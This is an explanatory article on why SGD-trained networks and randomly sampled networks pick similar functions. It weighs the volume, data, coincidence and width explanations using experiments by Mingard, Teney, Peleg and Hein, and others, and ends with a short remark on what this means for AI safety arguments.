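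The theorems have important limits. They use different weight distributions, since only the second rescales the product. The first also keeps the training-loss threshold fixed as the width grows, which leaves open whether a stricter threshold at each width would make random sampling succeed. The first theorem's proof also doesn't carry over to ordinary ReLU networks, because the entries of the matrix would not become independent. In a wide random network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32.

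The failure at large widths is consistent with the teacher-network theorems because they make different assumptions about the data. Madhow and Wang's guarantee requires n to grow at least in proportion to the width, whereas Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed while the width goes to infinity. The teacher theorems also draw training and test examples from the same distribution, so a network that does badly on typical test examples would probably have failed on some training examples too. In the matrix problem, every test measurement is perpendicular to the training data, and a network can fit all the training measurements and get every test measurement wrong.

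## Explanations for the agreement, and experiments that separate them

None of these theorems explains why trained and sampled networks mislabel the same images. There are four main candidate explanations, and more than one could be right.

| Explanation | Why the probabilities would match | What should weaken the match |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | SGD reaches a fitting function about as often as its volume suggests | A posterior that spreads its probability more evenly |
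| Data | Every accurate method finds the same test examples hard | Test data without shared hard examples |
| Coincidence | SGD and random weights have separate preferences for simple functions | An architecture whose random weights produce complex functions |
| Width | Training barely changes the features of a very wide network, so it behaves like a linear model | Narrow networks, or training that changes the features |

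### The volume explanation

This explanation relies on some functions having far more volume than others, which is true even for a network with two binary inputs and no hidden layer. It has one weight for each input and a constant, and it outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the inputs plus the constant is above zero. A reader commenting on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a blog post about the 2020 results, calculated the volumes when all three numbers are drawn uniformly from the same range around zero. The function that outputs 1 for every input has 13/48 of the volume, "or" has 2/48, and "and" has 1/48.

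For larger networks, Mingard and colleagues rely on a result from algorithmic information theory, which studies how briefly a program can describe an object. It puts a ceiling on the probability of each function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. If a is 1, the upper bound on P(f) is about 1,000 times lower for a function that takes ten more bits to describe. An architecture that gave every function the same probability could also satisfy this inequality, so researchers still have to measure how uneven P(f) is.

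Mingard and colleagues then link volume to training. They call the set of starting weights from which SGD ends at a function its basin of attraction. This basin may differ in size from the function's volume. But they argue that if volumes differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, the other influences on SGD are probably too small to change the overall order of the functions.

The correlation between log₁₀ P_SGD and log₁₀ P_B depends strongly on how widely log₁₀ P_B varies. Suppose, for illustration, that log₁₀ P_SGD equals log₁₀ P_B plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, or one order of magnitude. The correlation is then 0.995 if log₁₀ P_B has a standard deviation of 10, 0.71 if the standard deviation is 1, and 0.10 if it is 0.1.

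Mingard and colleagues also draw an analogy with evolution, which they call the "arrival of the frequent". Many different RNA sequences can fold into the same shape. Schaper and Louis argued in 2014 that evolution should reach a shape with a probability roughly proportional to the share of random sequences that produce it. If one shape comes from 1 in 1,000 sequences and another from 1 in a billion, a million random mutants would include, on average, about 1,000 with the common shape and 0.001 with the rare one. Even if the rare shape worked better, the population would usually settle on another shape before the rare one appeared. The shapes found in natural RNA also tend to be those that many sequences produce.

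Unlike the Langevin argument, the evolutionary argument doesn't require the process to run until its starting point no longer matters, so it suits experiments that stop at the first pass without training errors. But mutations are random, whereas SGD moves in a direction that lowers the error. SGD routinely fits 10,000 MNIST images, which a random draw would do at most once in about 10^70 attempts, so it can't be reaching functions in proportion to their volume across all of weight space. The explanation can apply only to functions that fit the training data, and the analogy gives no reason why a directed search should find those in proportion to their volume.

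### Randomising some of the training labels

If the volume explanation is right, making P_B more even should weaken the correlation. Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20% of the labels in a training set of 10,000 MNIST images. They used squared-error loss, 50 test images and the network with two hidden layers.

| Training labels | Average error, SGD | Average error, NNGP |
|---|---|---|
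| All correct | 2.64% | 3.22% |
| 20% randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% |

SGD was slightly more accurate than the NNGP with correct labels, but made more than twice as many mistakes with randomised labels. (The paper calls the optimiser SGD in some places and Adam in another.) With randomised labels, the functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the NNGP draws but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. SGD still found the functions that the posterior favoured, but about three-quarters of its runs produced functions that did not appear among the NNGP draws.

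Mingard and colleagues attribute this to weaker bias in the posterior. They used expectation propagation to estimate P_B for functions with different numbers of mistakes on 100 test images. As they randomised more labels, the probability fell less steeply with each extra mistake. With 20% of labels randomised, the probability no longer fell fast enough to outweigh the growing number of possible labellings. The huge number of less accurate functions should therefore dominate.

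Weaker bias is unlikely to be the whole reason for the mismatch, because the NNGP posterior was still extremely uneven. The experiment used 100,000 samples, so the 24.3% of SGD runs that ended at shared functions can have found at most 24,300 different ones. These functions accounted for 99.3% of the NNGP's probability, although 50 images have about 10^15 possible labellings.

The NNGP may also have been a poor stand-in for random sampling here. If a random label is right half the time, about 1,000 of the 10,000 training labels were wrong. The real network needed suitable hidden weights to fit them, and the NNGP leaves out this effect. Real networks sampled at random that fitted the same labels might have made as many mistakes as the network trained with SGD.

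Guess and check could test this on a small scale. Researchers could take 16 images of zeros and sevens, flip one or two labels, and compare sampled networks with trained ones. If both lost the same amount of accuracy, the NNGP would be the likely source of the mismatch in the larger experiment. If only the trained networks got much worse, the problem would be the claim that SGD follows the posterior.

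Average errors have been easier to predict. Mingard and colleagues point out that Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated an error bound from P(S) that strictly applies only to random sampling. The bound still gave fairly tight predictions for SGD-trained networks, and it rose with their error as more labels were randomised. This supports a broad link between the posterior and SGD, but it doesn't show that SGD and random sampling return the same functions.

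### How much the data can explain

Shared accuracy and shared hard examples can produce much of the MNIST correlation on their own. The choice of test images also affects the function probabilities. When Mingard and colleagues switched to a second set of 100 images but kept the network and training procedure the same, the function with no mistakes became considerably more probable, and the most common function with one mistake became less probable.

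But the training data alone do not determine the predictions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The correct label was 1 if dividing the sum of the list by M left a remainder of at most M/2, and they used M = 10, 7 and 4. With a smaller M, the label changes more often as the sum increases, so the rule is harder for a network biased towards smooth functions.

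ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three rules, but they generalised only when M was 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised on all three after tuning. The data were the same, so the architecture must have affected how the networks filled in the missing cases.

The data could still explain which examples are hard for architectures that already suit the task. The best test is to compare one architecture's SGD runs with another architecture's posterior.

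### Whether SGD has its own preference for simplicity

Several studies have found that SGD learns simple patterns first. In one from 2017, cited by Pakman and colleagues, Arpit and others found that networks tend to learn these patterns before they memorise noise. Networks also learn the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts, which is called spectral bias. SGD could therefore return simple functions because it stops before it reaches complex ones, regardless of the volume each kind occupies in parameter space.

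Teney and colleagues followed this process in small networks that learned a photograph. Each network trained on one-ninth of the pixels to predict a pixel's brightness from its coordinates. They broke the picture each network produced into waves and measured its complexity as the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave. For example, a wave of size 3 with frequency 1 and a wave of size 1 with frequency 9 give a complexity of (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/4 = 3.

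The ReLU networks had low complexity before training, however large their starting weights were. Training raised their complexity only about as much as was needed to fit the training pixels.

This suggests that the two preferences for simplicity may both come from the architecture. The starting network is a random draw from P(f). If most such draws are simple, and training adds only the complexity needed to fit the data, the first network that fits will tend to be simple too.

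To separate the architecture's contribution from that of gradient descent, we need an architecture whose random weights do not favour simple functions. Teney and colleagues built one by adding up waves of every frequency without favouring any. With random weights, it produces functions that look like white noise. They trained it by gradient descent on 40% of a photograph's pixels. It fitted those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked essentially random, so gradient descent did not make up for the missing bias towards simple functions.

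A simplified version with a row of four pixels shows why. Four waves can be combined to produce any pattern on this row, and the network has one weight for each wave. After scaling, the waves' values are (0.5, 0.71, 0, 0.5) at the first pixel and (0.5, 0, 0.71, −0.5) at the second. A gradient step for the first pixel changes the weights in proportion to that pixel's four values. The resulting change at the second pixel is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0 + 0 × 0.71 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0. The same is true of every other pair of pixels, so training on one pixel leaves the rest at their random starting values.

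If the randomly sampled weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the four outputs are independent too, so knowing one gives no information about the others. In this case of linear regression, gradient descent and random sampling return exactly the same distribution, and both are useless for prediction. SGD can therefore match the posterior perfectly without generalising, because good predictions also require the posterior to favour the right functions.

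Teney and colleagues also report that Chiang and colleagues' finding, that random networks generalise if they fit the training data, does not hold for this architecture. They give no figures for the test, but we expect the same result from the four-pixel example. If every labelling is equally probable, guess and check gets half of a two-class test set right on average.

They also varied the bias more gradually, by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, a larger multiplier makes random networks more complex. On the remainder task, the best multiplier for networks with Gaussian activations increased as the rule became more complex.

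In another experiment, each training image showed a digit beside a band whose shade usually matched the digit's value. A network could predict the value from the digit or from the shade, which was the simpler clue. Networks with small multipliers relied on the shade. Networks with intermediate multipliers learned the digit best, and those with larger multipliers learned it less well. The complexity of a random network therefore helped to predict which of two successful rules the trained network would learn.

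Weakening the simplicity bias can also make trained networks perform worse on ordinary tasks. In deep tanh networks with large random weights, each layer amplifies small differences between inputs, so similar inputs can end up with unrelated outputs. Researchers call this the chaotic regime. According to Pakman and colleagues, a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications* by Mingard, Rees and others found that moving networks towards this regime weakens their simplicity bias and harms generalisation. If SGD had an equally strong simplicity bias of its own, it should have compensated for the weakened one.

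These experiments count against the coincidence explanation, but they don't rule it out. Changing the activation function or the scale of the weights also changes the gradients, so it may have altered SGD's own bias along with P(f). Most of the measurements are of accuracy or complexity rather than how often each method returns each function.

The seven-input Boolean network could provide a more direct test. Researchers could choose 16 training inputs and ten test inputs, and the test inputs would have only 1,024 possible labellings. Even if random weights had no bias, about one draw in 65,536 would fit the training labels, so 10^10 draws would give about 150,000 fitting networks. They could repeat the comparison with several multipliers. If the same functions gained and lost probability under SGD and random sampling as the multiplier changed, the architecture would be affecting both methods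 in the same way.

SGD has some inductive bias of its own, since Peleg and Hein made it much more accurate by rescaling the initial weights, which has no effect on P_B. Small-batch noise is probably not the main source of this bias. Mingard and colleagues note that SGD and full-batch gradient descent differ little in how well they generalise, compared with the difference between generalising and not generalising.

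### The starting point and the length of training

Liu and colleagues' experiment with ResNet18 also changed SGD's result without changing P_B. Only the starting weights differed, so the accurate solutions had the same volume. But when SGD started from weights that had learned random labels, it ended at much less accurate solutions. A large volume of accurate solutions can therefore, at most, make SGD likely to reach one from ordinary starting weights.

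Teney and colleagues found that the effects of unusual starting weights can fade with training. In preliminary experiments, they trained networks on a rapidly varying wave pattern and then on a smoother one. ReLU networks kept some of the rapid variation at first but lost it after enough training, while tanh networks kept more of it early on. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer before the second task, the ReLU networks showed no trace of the first pattern, but the tanh networks still did.

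The two results may differ because learning slowed down sooner in ResNet18 than in the networks in the wave experiment. A classifier's gradients become small once it labels every training example correctly, so ResNet18 could stop close to its poor starting point. The networks in the wave experiment had to match continuous values, so their weights could keep changing for longer. Training both kinds of network for different lengths of time would test this.

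The length of training also helps distinguish two versions of the volume explanation. If SGD matches the posterior because it reaches common functions first, the match should appear as soon as the network fits the training data. If SGD resembles a Langevin process, the match should improve as training continues.

Overtraining on MNIST made SGD's predictions match the NNGP's more closely, and Mingard and colleagues suggest that it brought SGD closer to its long-run behaviour. But with only 16 training images, extra training moved Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check networks away from the posterior and made them much more accurate on average. If the optimiser had preserved the posterior, their average accuracy would not have changed.

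Longer training makes little difference on MNIST, perhaps because SGD and random sampling both tend to find weights near the edge of the region that fits the training data. SGD normally stops soon after it enters this region, so it should be near the edge. Random sampling can return weights from anywhere inside, but in many dimensions nearly all the volume is near the edge, so most sampled networks would be there too. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, for example, 99.996% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. SGD could still differ from random sampling by favouring some parts of the edge over others.

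### Whether the agreement depends on very wide networks

The exact result for linear regression would be more relevant if training barely changed a network's features, the values its hidden units compute. In the infinite-width limit described by the NTK, each weight moves so little that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Mingard and colleagues note that this makes it possible to prove a link between gradient descent and posterior sampling. The experiments used layers with 1,024 units, so the agreement might hold only for wide networks.

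If so, the NTK should describe SGD at least as well as the NNGP does, but the NTK did worse on MNIST. The agreement should also fade in small networks, but SGD's function probabilities correlated with those from actual random draws in the Boolean network, which had only 40 units in each hidden layer.

The Boolean result is less decisive than it looks, because the network may have been able to fit its training examples without changing its features much, even though its layers were narrow. It had 2,001 weights and only 32 training examples, about 63 weights per example.

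Peleg and Hein's results also count against width as the explanation, because the accuracy gap between SGD and guess and check grew as their networks became wider. But the results are consistent with the idea that the agreement depends on how much the features change. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so a small relative change in the weights can correct a training error. Smaller starting weights usually allow the features to change more. This, along with the vanishing gradients that Peleg and Hein identified, could help explain why SGD's accuracy was close to guess and check's only with large starting weights.

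A better experiment would keep the architecture and training set fixed, vary the scale of the starting weights, and measure how far the hidden units' values move during training. If the match with P_B weakened steadily as these values moved further, this would support the explanation. The researchers would need to compare networks after the same reduction in training loss, so that early stopping could not produce the same pattern.

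### Volume or simplicity

Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias, not an alternative to it. Random weights favour simple functions, so if the correct function is simple, the networks that generalise well will fill a large volume. They also object that volume is a poor basic explanation because whether a function generalises well depends on the correct answers outside the training set, while simplicity bias can be defined without them.

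On the remainder task, ReLU networks are biased toward the same functions whether M is 10 or 4, but different functions generalise well in the two cases. The volume hypothesis can therefore be true of an architecture on one task and false on another.

"Simplicity" also needs a definition. Teney and colleagues used three measures, based on wave frequency, polynomial order and compressibility, which were closely correlated in random networks. But activation functions produced distinctive patterns that none of the measures captured, and some networks failed on the remainder task even after tuning. Two functions can be equally simple by one of these measures and still have very different probabilities, so any single measure captures only part of the information in P(f).

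Readers of *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* raised a similar problem. The post describes the favoured functions as having low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. One commenter objected that the experiments used a much more limited measure, since no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Mingard agreed that it was not the best measure here.

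Simplicity bias explains why randomly sampled networks generalise, but not why SGD would return the same functions with similar probabilities.

### The double-descent objection

Another objection is that random sampling could not reproduce double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets larger. The error usually peaks near the point where the network is just large enough to fit its training data. If SGD shows this pattern and random sampling does not, the two methods can't be equivalent.

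The peak itself does not clearly distinguish them. Suppose a linear model has two weights and two training examples, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). If the true weights are (1, 1), the correct labels are 2 and 1.9. If someone records the second label as 2.0, the only weights that fit are (2, 0), so an error of 0.1 in one label changes each weight by 1. Any method that fits the data must return these weights, whether it uses gradients or random draws.

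In a larger linear model, many weight settings fit the training data, but gradient descent from suitable Gaussian starting weights and exact posterior sampling still produce the same distribution, so if test error falls again for one method, it must also fall for the other.

The objection is stronger for neural networks, because Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped SGD but not guess and check. However, Pakman and colleagues found that extra width helped random sampling slightly, so the result depends on the network and the task.

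Random sampling is also defined for only part of the double-descent curve. If a network is too small to fit the training set, random sampling never returns anything, while SGD still returns a network that fits some of the data. Some networks also show double descent during training, and random sampling has no equivalent of training time. These differences show that the methods are not interchangeable in general, but they don't contradict a correlation among networks that fit the data.

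### Whether to call SGD Bayesian

In their title, Mingard and colleagues ask whether SGD is a Bayesian sampler and answer "Well, almost". Random sampling is Bayesian by definition. It is disputed whether similar results are enough to call SGD Bayesian too.

*Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calls the description reasonable but recommends saying more directly that SGD is more likely to find functions that fill a larger volume. This wording doesn't suggest that SGD calculates or represents any probabilities.

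The word also obscures how much SGD's result depends on the starting weights. Suppose every weight and constant in a ReLU network with two hidden layers starts at zero. Every hidden unit then outputs zero, so the gradient is zero for everything except the output constant. The network therefore gives every input the same label throughout training and never fits a training set with two classes. These starting weights don't affect P_B, because its weight distribution is chosen separately.

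Mingard and colleagues also suggest that their result helps to justify measuring uncertainty with deep ensembles. If each trained network were a posterior sample, the share of networks that chose a label would estimate that label's posterior probability. A correlation over several orders of magnitude is not enough to make this estimate accurate. If a label has a probability of 10% under the posterior and 30% under SGD, the two values are close on a logarithmic scale, but the ensemble overstates the posterior probability threefold.

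### Use in arguments about AI safety

*Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* argues that aligning AI systems requires understanding how and why they work, and that this research contributes to that understanding. It makes no claim about which goals training would give an advanced system.

The experiments show a problem with predicting the outcome of training by counting possibilities. If every labelling of the MNIST test set were equally likely, the average error would be 50%, but SGD's average error was 1.88%. A prediction about goals would likewise need some estimate of how probable each outcome is, whether the outcomes are good or bad.

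Such a prediction also could not rely on the posterior alone. SGD's results changed with the starting weights even when P_B stayed the same, so the path training takes can matter.

Function probabilities on an ordinary test set are also a poor guide to how networks behave in new situations. In the experiment with digits and shaded bands, a network could predict the right value from either clue as long as the two matched. The researchers could tell which clue it had learned to use only by testing it on images where the digit and the band did not match.
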